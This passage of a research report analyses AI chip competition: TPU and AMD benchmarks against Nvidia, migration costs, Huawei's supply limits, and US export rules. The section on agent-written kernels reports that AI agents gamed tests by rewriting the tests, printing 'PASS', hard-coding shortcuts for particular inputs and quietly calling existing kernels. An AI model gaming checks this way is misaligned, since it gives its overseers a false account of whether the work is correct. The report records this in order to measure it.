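|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens a second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens, at a 20-second response time | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens a second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token, with 256 requests at once | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |

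The TPU is slower than Nvidia's chips in most of the tests but wins on cost because it costs less per hour. The test's rules also favored the TPU by having every chip use 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's chips can also use 4-bit arithmetic, which the TPU v7 lacks, and they lead when they do, with some loss of quality. The rules also kept systems from processing prompts and generating answers on separate groups of chips. When Ibarra and colleagues allowed this for Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 system, which already supports it well, Nvidia gained an advantage of about 30 percent at medium response times. So the result supports the modest claim that PyTorch software on TPUs is now good enough for a lower chip price to matter.

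AMD's results depend heavily on when its chips are tested. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* reports that the speed of one AMD chip on this model rose up to 19-fold between February and May 2026 through changes in software and settings alone. The first test was four days after the model's release. Lock-in can therefore mean waiting weeks or months for a rival chip to perform well on a new model. The delay seems to be shrinking. AMD says that its chips took the lead within days of the MiniMax-M3 model's release and that Nvidia then caught up quickly.

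Meta has published the best evidence on training. Zhang and colleagues, who work at Meta and AMD, moved the training of Meta's recommendation models to tens of thousands of AMD's MI350X chips. Across a representative set of models, the AMD chips averaged 101 percent of the speed of Nvidia's B200. Code moved directly from Nvidia chips had run much slower, and the engineers' changes made training up to 1.5 times faster. RCCL, AMD's library for passing data between chips, started at half the speed of Nvidia's equivalent, NCCL, and ended within 10 to 15 percent of it.

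That near tie somewhat overstates how well AMD's chip compares. Meta limits its B200s to 750 watts so that air can cool them, but it allowed the MI350X 1,000 watts, the same as Nvidia's standard B200. If each chip draws its limit, the AMD chip does about 24 percent less work per watt. Recommendation models also differ from the language models behind chatbots. Meta has trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350X chips but hasn't published a comparison.

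### What a migration costs

Companies report very different amounts of effort for migration, partly because some had more work to do. Modular (2025), which sells portable AI software, said it got its product running well on AMD's MI355 in two weeks. Adapting the new TPU software to its first model took Google and its partners hundreds of engineering hours, according to Ibarra and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues don't give a total for Meta, but their paper has 58 authors, which suggests that the project was large.

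At an AMD event in July 2026, Anthropic's head of computing, Tom Brown, said the company had expected a big project when it first tried AMD's MI355 chip. Instead, he said, one engineer left Claude, Anthropic's AI model, working over a weekend and had a leading model running on Monday, with its speed still rising (李, *一周末打通AMD全套适配*). In November, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the work took about three days instead of up to 12 months. Both accounts probably describe the same migration, which covered prompt processing for one model, not a full service. Anthropic benefits from publicity for Claude, but according to AMD it also plans to install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, starting in the first half of 2027, so it is prepared to rely on the result.

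The importance of these costs depends on the size of the buyer. Suppose a migration takes ten engineers a year and costs $5 million, and the new chips are 19 percent cheaper to use, as the TPU was against the B200 at 100 tokens a second. The spending at which the move pays for itself within a year is:

break-even yearly spending = migration cost ÷ saving rate = $5 million ÷ 0.19 ≈ $26 million

That is roughly the price of 700 B200s. A company that spends $4 billion a year would save $760 million, so even a migration that cost ten times as much would be easy to justify. If AI agents cut the migration cost to $100,000, the break-even falls to about $530,000, or 14 chips. Agents could make switching worthwhile for thousands of smaller buyers, but they hardly change the decision for Microsoft or Meta.

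The software work also recurs with new chips. AMD's next chip, the MI455X, has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, according to Shan and colleagues, so programmers will have to rewrite or retest many kernels. Nvidia's Rubin is much closer to its predecessor.

### Kernels written by AI agents

If agents could reliably write fast kernels for any chip, CUDA's libraries would lose most of their value as a barrier. In tests from mid-2026, agents often produced kernels that looked fast but failed under stricter conditions.

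*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tested seven leading models on an Nvidia H200. The best, GPT-5.5, wrote kernels that ran at 0.88 times PyTorch's speed when PyTorch used a faster arithmetic mode, which a realistic user would switch on. With that mode off, the kernels appeared to be 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch's. Hidden tests also showed that models had written shortcuts that worked only for particular input values.

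*FastKernels* (2026) gave five agents 384 tasks based on real models. Individual kernels became 1.6 to 6.6 times faster, but complete models gained at most 1.25 times. Part of this gap is arithmetic. If a kernel takes up a share p of the running time and becomes s times faster, the whole model speeds up by:

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

If a kernel takes a quarter of a model's running time and becomes five times faster, the whole model runs 1 ÷ (0.75 + 0.05), or 1.25, times as fast. More seriously, only 20 percent of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly in the complete model without changes.

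Both tests compared agents with existing software, but a company switching from Nvidia needs kernels that may not exist yet. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) comes closer to that case. It took 30 operations from records of systems with more than 10,000 chips and tested models on writing some of them in FlyDSL, a language for AMD's chips. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max produced correct results 84.8 percent of the time but used FlyDSL only 43.8 percent of the time, because it often called PyTorch's existing kernels instead, which would fail on a chip that lacks them.

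AMD has seen similar cheating in its kernel-writing agent, GEAK. Shan and colleagues report that GEAK's developers had to stop agents from rewriting the tests, and that another AMD tool checks for programs that only print "PASS". With such checks in place, GEAK made one complete system about 22 percent faster. Meta's engineers had agents apply tuning methods that people had already developed, and the resulting kernels ran 1.6 to 2 times faster. Meta's agents also repair translated CUDA code until it compiles, and write replacements for small libraries that AMD lacks.

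Models have improved since those tests. Attention kernels are among the hardest to write, and in November *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reported agent-written ones that matched or beat the best published versions. It also cites a finding by Shui and colleagues that agents with human help beat fully autonomous agents on every kernel in a contest. Anthropic's migration suggests a company with expert staff and a strong model can already avoid most of the manual work. A company without experts would have more trouble telling whether a fast kernel is correct.

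Agents also help Nvidia, which has worked with the coding company Cursor to run them across whole kernel libraries. Each agent needs chips to test its code, and Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD has less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable capacity for internal development. Agents may be easing AMD's shortage of CUDA-class engineers, but AMD may then run short of test machines. It could fix that by selling fewer of the chips it makes and using them for testing.

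Better kernels can't overcome slow links between chips. AMD's MI355X system connects eight chips at full speed, while Nvidia's GB200 system connects 72. SemiAnalysis expected exchanges among many chips to be at least 18 times slower on the AMD system. AMD's Helios rack will also connect 72 chips, so AMD's position for the largest models depends on delivering those racks.

### Chips named in research papers

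Most researchers can't assign a team to moving their code to other chips, so the chips they use give some idea of lock-in among small users. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the chips named in AI papers, with figures after 1 June projected. Nvidia accounts for 44,715 of 49,339 mentions, or 90.6 percent, almost unchanged from the 90.5 percent that the reported growth rates imply for 2025. AMD's mentions nearly doubled, from 251 to 472, but are still only 1 percent of the total. TPU mentions fell 7 percent.

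These figures are a poor measure of computing power. A paper counts the same whether the work used one chip or ten thousand, and companies such as Google and Anthropic publish few details of their largest systems. The index also lags behind purchases. Mentions of Nvidia's H100 and H200 more than doubled in 2026, as chips installed in 2024 and 2025 began to appear in papers. If agents started to free small users from CUDA in mid-2026, the effect would probably not appear in the index before 2027 or 2028.

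### Software or supply

One view is that software is the main barrier to Nvidia's rivals and that this barrier is now falling. The research papers fit this view, as do the complaints of Google's customers. Even Microsoft, a very large buyer, dropped AMD after the MI300X, partly because of bad software and partly because of unreliable memory, according to Shan and colleagues. Microsoft has since agreed to install AMD's Helios.

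The other view is that large buyers overcame this barrier years ago and now buy whatever chips they can get. Google has run its services on TPUs for a decade. Patel, Xie and Nishball wrote in *TPUv7* (November 2025) that the two best models at the time, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3, ran mostly on TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Meta began running finished models on AMD chips in 2024, and those chips can now run more than 60 percent of its production model types, weighted by resource use. Among contracts that disclose their size in gigawatts, Air Street Press counts 16 of OpenAI's 26 gigawatts and 5 of Anthropic's 6 as non-Nvidia, though most of that capacity does not exist yet.

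For a forecast based on computing power, the second view is more accurate, because the buyers with the strongest software teams also buy most of the chips. Supply also limits how much better software can change in the next two years. If CUDA stopped mattering tomorrow, the packaging AMD has reserved for 2026 would let it roughly double its share, and Nvidia would lose around five percentage points. By 2031 TSMC could have moved much more capacity to whichever designers had the orders, so software should count for more in longer-range forecasts.

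Waiting lists would help show which view is right. If AMD had unsold chips while buyers queued for Nvidia's, software or some other weakness would be holding AMD back. If both sold out at similar prices for the same measured performance, supply would be the constraint. So far, slow Helios production points to supply, but the share rights that AMD gave OpenAI and Meta point to weak demand. Shan and colleagues value those rights at up to about 105 percent of the chips' price if AMD's shares reach $600 and both companies buy enough chips. The OpenAI deal came before Anthropic's weekend migration, so the discounts in AMD's next large contracts will be better evidence.

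A clearer test will come when Nvidia's chips are no longer scarce. If buyers still depend on CUDA, those that bought AMD chips only because they couldn't get Nvidia's will switch back, even at a higher price. Otherwise, Nvidia will have to cut its prices to keep customers.

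## Estimating what Chinese chipmakers can supply

Chinese designers now sell most of the AI chips bought in China, but their chips provide only a few percent of the world's new AI computing power. Reports about Nvidia's losses in China often confuse these two shares. Huawei can win customers who can't buy Nvidia's best chips even if its own chips are slow and scarce. Chinese designers' share of their home market affects how much pressure Washington can put on Chinese buyers. Their world output determines whether one of them could end Nvidia's majority or add to the number of firms a government has to reach.

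### Who sells AI chips in China

The investment bank Bernstein estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from 66 percent in 2024 to 40 percent in 2025, and projected 8 percent for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports these estimates beside a table of 2025 shipments that it credits to TrendForce. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) credits the same shipment figures to another research firm, IDC, which is the more likely source because TrendForce's own market shares for 2025 are quite different. IDC has since published shares for the first half of 2026.

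| Firm | Chips shipped in China, 2025 | Share, 2025 | Share, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 55% | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | 7% |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4% | not given |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | 4% |
| Hygon | 83,000 | 2% | 3% |

Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000.

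IDC's 34 percent is more than four times Bernstein's projection and is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Jensen Huang said in May that Nvidia's share in China was zero. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that in July the US official in charge of export controls told Congress that exports of the H200 had been "minimal". 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it had counted. Its count may include weaker cards that need no licence, older stock or smuggled chips. It is safe to conclude that Nvidia has lost its majority in China, though it may still hold a substantial share.

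Nvidia's 678,000 chips were 34 percent of the total, which implies a total of about 2 million. IDC counted 1.9 million in the first half of 2025, according to Invest in China's *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market*. Chinese designers therefore replaced Nvidia's chips without adding many to the total, in a year when worldwide sales of AI computing power more than doubled. China's computing power may have grown faster than its chip count, since Huawei's main chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has on paper about five times the computing power of Nvidia's H20.

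TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI servers to fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). Domestic chip suppliers' share would rise from 46 to 56 percent, and the share of chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would rise from 20 to 23 percent. Custom chips are thus gaining share in China as well as in the United States.

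### Counting chips by their scarcest part

If a company runs out of processor dies, memory or packaging, it can't use its surplus of the others, so the scarcest part limits its output. For Huawei that part is high-bandwidth memory. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. In later trade talks Chinese officials asked Washington to relax those limits but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from SemiAnalysis. The calculation is short:

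finished chips = memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip × share of packages that work

Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks of HBM. Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in the month between the announcement of the HBM controls and their enforcement. If 70 percent of packages work, that is enough for 7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.7, or about 600,000 chips. Patel and colleagues expected ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 175,000 chips at the same rate. They estimated 250,000 to 300,000 chips, without allowing for faulty packages.

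They concluded that without more foreign memory Huawei could not make even 1 million chips in 2026. Epoch AI now expects it to make 1.5 million, which agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans. Foreign memory left over from 2025 explains some of the difference. Huawei also redesigned its products to need less HBM. The Ascend 950DT uses four stacks instead of eight, and the Ascend 950PR probably uses a slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes in large volumes.

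| Source of memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 345,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | **880,000** |

The chip numbers and the total of 880,000 come from Epoch AI. The rest of the last column follows from its estimate that an Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100. Chinese HBM supports about a seventh of the computing power, and foreign HBM supports more than two fifths. The smuggling figures are speculative, because Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung's memory.

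The 950PR's slower memory makes it better suited to processing prompts than to generating answers. A chip that processes a prompt does many calculations on each piece of data it fetches, so slow memory slows it down little. To generate an answer, the chip must read the model's weights again and again, so the 950DT, with memory that delivers 4 terabytes a second compared with the 950PR's 1.6, is far better for that task.

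### SMIC's capacity and yield

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's leading foundry and makes most of Huawei's new processor dies. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that its advanced factories could process 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The number of usable chips depends on yield, the share of dies without a fatal defect. If defects fall at random, yield shrinks exponentially as dies get larger:

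yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137-square-millimetre phone processor and an assumed yield of 70 percent. The same defect density would give the following results for Huawei's AI chips, each of which joins two dies.

| Chip | Area of each die | Dies per wafer | Yield | Two-die chips per wafer | H100-equivalents per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
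| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 7 | 6 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 25 | 13 |

On these assumptions, the 950 gives Huawei twice as much computing power per wafer as the 910C, although each chip is slower. At 20,000 wafers a month, a third of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026, Huawei would get about 6 million chips a year. Even at a quarter of these yields, it would get 1.5 million, as many as Epoch AI expects it to make. SMIC's true yields are secret, and phone makers want the same factories, but memory still looks like a tighter limit than chip production.

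Huawei could also use the dies it had obtained from TSMC through shell companies. Each 910C contains two dies, so about 2.9 million dies would make 1.45 million chips. Patel and colleagues expected this supply to run out by mid-2026, so SMIC has to provide nearly all the dies from now on.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

The best-known forecast is *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He multiplied each company's expected number of chips by the chip speeds in its published plans. In his high case, which is the one often quoted, Huawei makes 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In his median case, Huawei makes less than 3 percent as much, falling to 1 percent by 2027.

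| Assumed production | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, median case | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Huawei, high case | 800,000 | 2,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Nvidia | 4,500,000 | 6,750,000 | 10,125,000 |
| **Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case** | **5%** | **4%** | **2%** |

McGuire also assumed that each new Nvidia chip would make up 20 percent of production in its first year and 80 percent in its second. IDC and Epoch AI now both estimate Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000 chips, the figure in McGuire's high case. He had called that case aggressive because it was double the highest public estimates then available for 2025.

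Forecasters have therefore underestimated Huawei's chip numbers by a factor of two or more. This has mattered little so far because Nvidia's lead in computing power is so large. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are less than 4 percent of that, and about 6 percent at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range.

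If Nvidia supplies 60 percent of the world's new computing power, the world total for 2026 is about 38 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's share is 2.3 percent. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes 80 percent of China's AI computing power, which would put China's share of the world total at about 3 percent. If Huawei makes only half, as IDC's chip counts suggest, China's share is just under 5 percent.

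Other measures give higher figures. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) projects that Chinese vendors will ship 2.1 million high-end chips in 2026, about 13 percent of the world market. Zhang's *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports, citing a Chinese research group, that China supplied 6 percent of the market by value in the first half of the year. It also cites a TrendForce forecast of 5 million high-end Chinese chips. Even if all 5 million were as fast as Huawei's average chip, China would supply only about 8 percent of the world's new computing power, too little for Chinese designers to end Nvidia's majority by themselves.

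### Huawei's plans to 2031

Huawei has published a schedule for its AI chips. Epoch AI compares it with Nvidia's plans and concludes that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind through 2030.

| Year | Huawei's plan | Nvidia's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Ascend 950: 2 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic | B300: 13.5 petaflops; Rubin begins shipping |
| 2027 | Ascend 960: twice the 950's speed, due late in the year | Rubin: 35 petaflops |
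| 2028 | Ascend 970: twice the 960's speed, close to a B200 from 2024 | Feynman: stacked processor dies on a 1.6-nanometre process |
| 2029 | Ascend 980: no published specifications | Feynman |
| 2030 | Ascend 990: Huawei's first AI chip with stacked dies | Possibly Feynman's successor |
| 2031 | Stacked dies as dense as a 1.4-nanometre process | No published plan |

On paper, Nvidia's best chip performs about 7 times as many operations per second as Huawei's in 2026 and 17.5 times as many in 2027, when Nvidia is selling Rubin in volume and Huawei's Ascend 960 has not yet arrived. The cause is manufacturing. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should add only about 20 percent, so Huawei has to get most of its planned gains from larger dies or more dies per package.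 Both raise the chance that a defect ruins an expensive part.

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM once its stock of foreign HBM is gone. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM, assumes that a smaller company, XMC, adds a tenth as much, and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
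|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT wafers a month for HBM, at year end | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| Nvidia's share of the world's HBM | 52% | 44% | 44% |

Nvidia's lead over Huawei in output is its lead in usable memory multiplied by its lead in computing power per gigabyte. In 2026 that is 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200 times. By 2028 CXMT's growth cuts the memory lead to 11 times, but Nvidia's faster chips raise its lead in computing power per gigabyte to 9 times, so its output is still about 100 times Huawei's. Huawei would make around 1 million H100-equivalents that year, and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

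The result depends a lot on the choice of measure and on Nvidia's growth. Measured by memory speed, which matters more when a chip is generating answers, Huawei's output reaches 3.2 percent of Nvidia's in 2028 instead of 1 percent. If Nvidia's output stayed at its 2026 level, Huawei's million H100-equivalents would be more than 4 percent of it. Leaving out the 950PR's slower memory makes less difference, because another 750,000 of those chips would add only 0.4 percentage points in 2028.

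### The case for faster catch-up

Chinese chipmakers are growing fastest in memory. CXMT's revenue reached 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, about seven times as much as a year earlier, according to Zhang. Production grew much less than revenue because a worldwide memory shortage raised CXMT's prices, but the company now has a lot of money to spend on factories. The shortage also gives it a reason to keep making ordinary memory, which is easier to produce than HBM.

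Epoch AI works through an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month and devote 30 percent of them to HBM, 18 times as much as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, and a smaller fraction of Nvidia's 2030 output, but it equals most of the AI computing power installed worldwide at the end of 2025. China could therefore have enough chips to train very capable models while its share of world supply remained small, and a government worried about those models would be wrong to take reassurance from that small share.

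Large-scale smuggling would have a similar effect. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could provide, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would make about 11 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI considers that much smuggling implausible.

Huawei also tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, joins 8,192 chips, which on paper equal about 4,100 H100s, while an Nvidia rack of 72 B300s equals about 180. But any chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with any other at full speed. In the SuperPoD, data between distant chips passes through several layers of shared links, and chips may wait while those links are busy. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how often this happens. Chip supply also limits how many SuperPoDs Huawei can build, since the 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026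 would fill only 39. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

State purchasing gives Chinese designers reliable customers. In 2025 many local computing centres had implicit instructions to "buy Chinese", and the government has since added domestic AI chips to an official procurement list. Tom's Hardware reports a draft plan to spend $295 billion on a national network of data centres with 80 percent domestic chips. This money can pay for factories and engineers, but it will not produce many more chips quickly, because Huawei already has more customers than it can serve. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and told buyers components were scarce.

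Lithography is the slowest part to fix. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and prints the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce errors. Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own advanced machines before 2030. Huawei's equipment company, SiCarrier, has raised $2.8 billion, and Huawei bought $7.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to SemiAnalysis.

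In the meantime, Huawei plans to stack one processor die on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. It has started with phone chips because they are small and run cool. If 70 percent of phone-sized dies work, about half of two-die stacks will work (0.7 × 0.7). On the same process, 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, and only about 1 percent of stacks made from them. Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing dies before bonding them, and US controls do not cover the main tools for that. Cooling two hot processors in one stack would still be difficult, and Nvidia plans to stack denser dies two years earlier.

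Most of these forecasts stop at 2030, six years before the last forecast date, 2036. For China's share of new computing power to rise from 3 percent in 2026 to 10 percent in 2036, its output would have to grow about 13 percent a year faster than the world's. If the share first fell to 1 percent in 2030, output would have to grow 47 percent a year faster from then on. A working Chinese EUV machine in the early 2030s or a long slump in Nvidia's sales could make that possible, but it seems unlikely without one of them.

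### Huawei's software and foreign sales

Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN, first released in 2018. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C delivered about 60 percent of an H100's performance, according to McGuire, compared with about 80 percent based on its specifications. Leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones to run the finished models.

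CANN's users have strong reasons to improve it, because many of them can't get enough Nvidia chips. Huawei has published much of the code and is connecting Ascend to PyTorch, Triton and vLLM. The Ascend 950 can also execute threads the way CUDA programs require, which earlier Ascends could not, so code written for Nvidia chips should be easier to adapt. AI agents that write kernels could speed up this work, as they did for AMD. Better software would help Huawei win customers from Nvidia, but it can't increase the number of chips Huawei makes while memory is short.

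The same shortage limits exports. Huawei has explored sales in Malaysia and Egypt, and Tom's Hardware reports that it plans to sell SuperPoDs in South Korea. None of these efforts has led to publicly known large deliveries. If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output, it would supply about 88,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.25% of the new computing power outside China. Beijing could send more abroad for diplomatic reasons, but that would leave fewer chips for Chinese developers, who are already short of them.

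### American and Chinese trade policy in December 2026

The US government halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the halt three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 it approved exports of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that the chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

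Beijing then kept out most of the H200s that the US had approved. In August 2026 it let ByteDance and Tencent import some under individual licences, but most of the up to 100,000 chips that the US allowed each company had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products of the H200's generation in the third quarter (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*), which would be 100,000 chips at about $24,000 each. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments, although the US approval still stands. Its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits.

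A new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries, which the earlier controls on physical shipments did not clearly prevent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main changes:

- **Remote access.** Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is equal to about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one.
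- **Existing services.** Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days.
- **Five more countries.** Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.
- **Foundries.** Chip designers that the US government has not approved have fewer ways to show a foundry that their chips fall outside the controls. This makes it harder to repeat Huawei's use of a shell company at TSMC.

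The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a worldwide licensing system. Restrictions on HBM and advanced chipmaking equipment remain. How well the new remote-access rule works depends heavily on Nvidia's market position. A data centre in Malaysia can avoid the rule by using Chinese chips, but for now it would struggle to get enough of them.

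### Whether controls create their own rivals

Huang and other critics argue that export controls give the Chinese market to Huawei and so finance a competitor that will eventually make the controls useless. Huang has valued that market at $50 billion. Chinese AI chip designers are growing. MetaX's revenue was 367 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and Moore Threads grew nearly nineteenfold from a small base.

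It is less clear that American controls caused this growth. If they were the main cause, Nvidia should have recovered when Washington allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200. Instead, Beijing turned most H200s away. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher cited by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep depending on better ones from Nvidia. The earlier bans may have caused Beijing's distrust, so the effects of American controls and Chinese policy are hard to separate. McGuire regarded Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 as a negotiating tactic, but that explanation has become less convincing because Beijing kept restricting imports after it won access to a much better chip.

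Huawei has gained customers but has not yet become a stronger competitor in world supply. Its computing output was about 4.5 percent of Nvidia's in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI expects less than 4 percent for 2026. Controls on memory and equipment explain much of this. Patel and colleagues estimated that with unlimited high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910C chips in 2026, or about 4 million H100-equivalents, which would be 17 percent of Nvidia's output. The estimate generously assumes that nothing else would have held Huawei back, but even half that share would be more than twice what Epoch AI expects.

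Controls on finished chips, such as a ban on Nvidia's, therefore give Huawei customers, while controls on chipmaking inputs such as HBM prevent Huawei from serving them. Washington could in principle lift the controls on chips and keep those on inputs, but this would immediately increase China's computing power. McGuire considered a case in which Nvidia exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026. Those chips would have provided more than three times as much computing power as the chips Huawei will make that year.

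The critics have a better case over the longer term, and it rests more on factories and tools than on Huawei's chip sales. Chinese chipmakers that can't buy foreign equipment turn to SiCarrier and other local toolmakers. One of these, Naura, introduced its own machine for bonding stacked dies in March 2026. If these toolmakers succeed in the 2030s, Washington's equipment controls, which have done the most to limit China's output, would lose their effect. Washington has already lost some influence over Chinese buyers, because companies that no longer receive Nvidia's chips have little reason to fear being cut off.

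## Estimating whether chip factories, memory and lithography stay concentrated

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD compete in chip design but rely on TSMC's factories and the same three memory makers. If Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI succeed with their own designs, they will probably rely on the same suppliers. The number of designers that account for 90 percent of supply could then double from three to six while TSMC still made almost all the chips.

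### What four designers used in 2025

According to Epoch AI, the same four companies used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic, meaning processor wafers from 3- to 5-nanometre processes. A more detailed version of its model gives 87 percent for packaging and 10 percent for logic.

Epoch AI estimates how much silicon, packaging and memory each designer used. It starts with the number of chips the designer sold, adjusts for unsold stock at Nvidia and AMD, and multiplies by the amount of each component in a chip, with an allowance for defects. It dates each component to when the factory used it, about eight to ten weeks before the sale.

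Total supply is harder to estimate. For logic, the model divides TSMC's revenue from each process by the price of a wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC's 3-nanometre revenue was $8.01 billion, which at $20,000 per wafer comes to about 400,000 wafers. If TSMC has 90 percent of the market, the world made about 445,000. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so the CoWoS figure relies on analysts' reports. The HBM figure is in dollars and rests mainly on Micron's statement that the 2025 market was worth $35 billion.

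| Component | Four designers' share, 2025 | Nvidia's share, 2024 | Nvidia's share, 2025 | Share of component cost, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | about 90% | 46% | 69% | 63% |
| CoWoS packaging | 87% to over 90% | 53% | 59% | 15% |
| Advanced logic | 10–12% | 5% | 7% | 13% |

AI chip designers can get more logic wafers by outbidding phone makers. Apple alone probably uses more 3-nanometre wafers than all four designers together. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have few other buyers, so making more AI chips requires new capacity for both. Packaging was the tighter limit at first. The four designers used 98 to 99 percent of packaging capacity around the end of 2024, but 83 to 86 percent from the spring of 2025. Memory then became the main limit, and their share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97 percent in the last quarter of 2025.

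A high share doesn't prove a shortage, because the model measures HBM supply by sales and AI chips are nearly the only use for HBM. The share would be high even if memory makers had idle factories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) provides better evidence. It describes all three memory makers as effectively sold out and cites reports that customers offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines.

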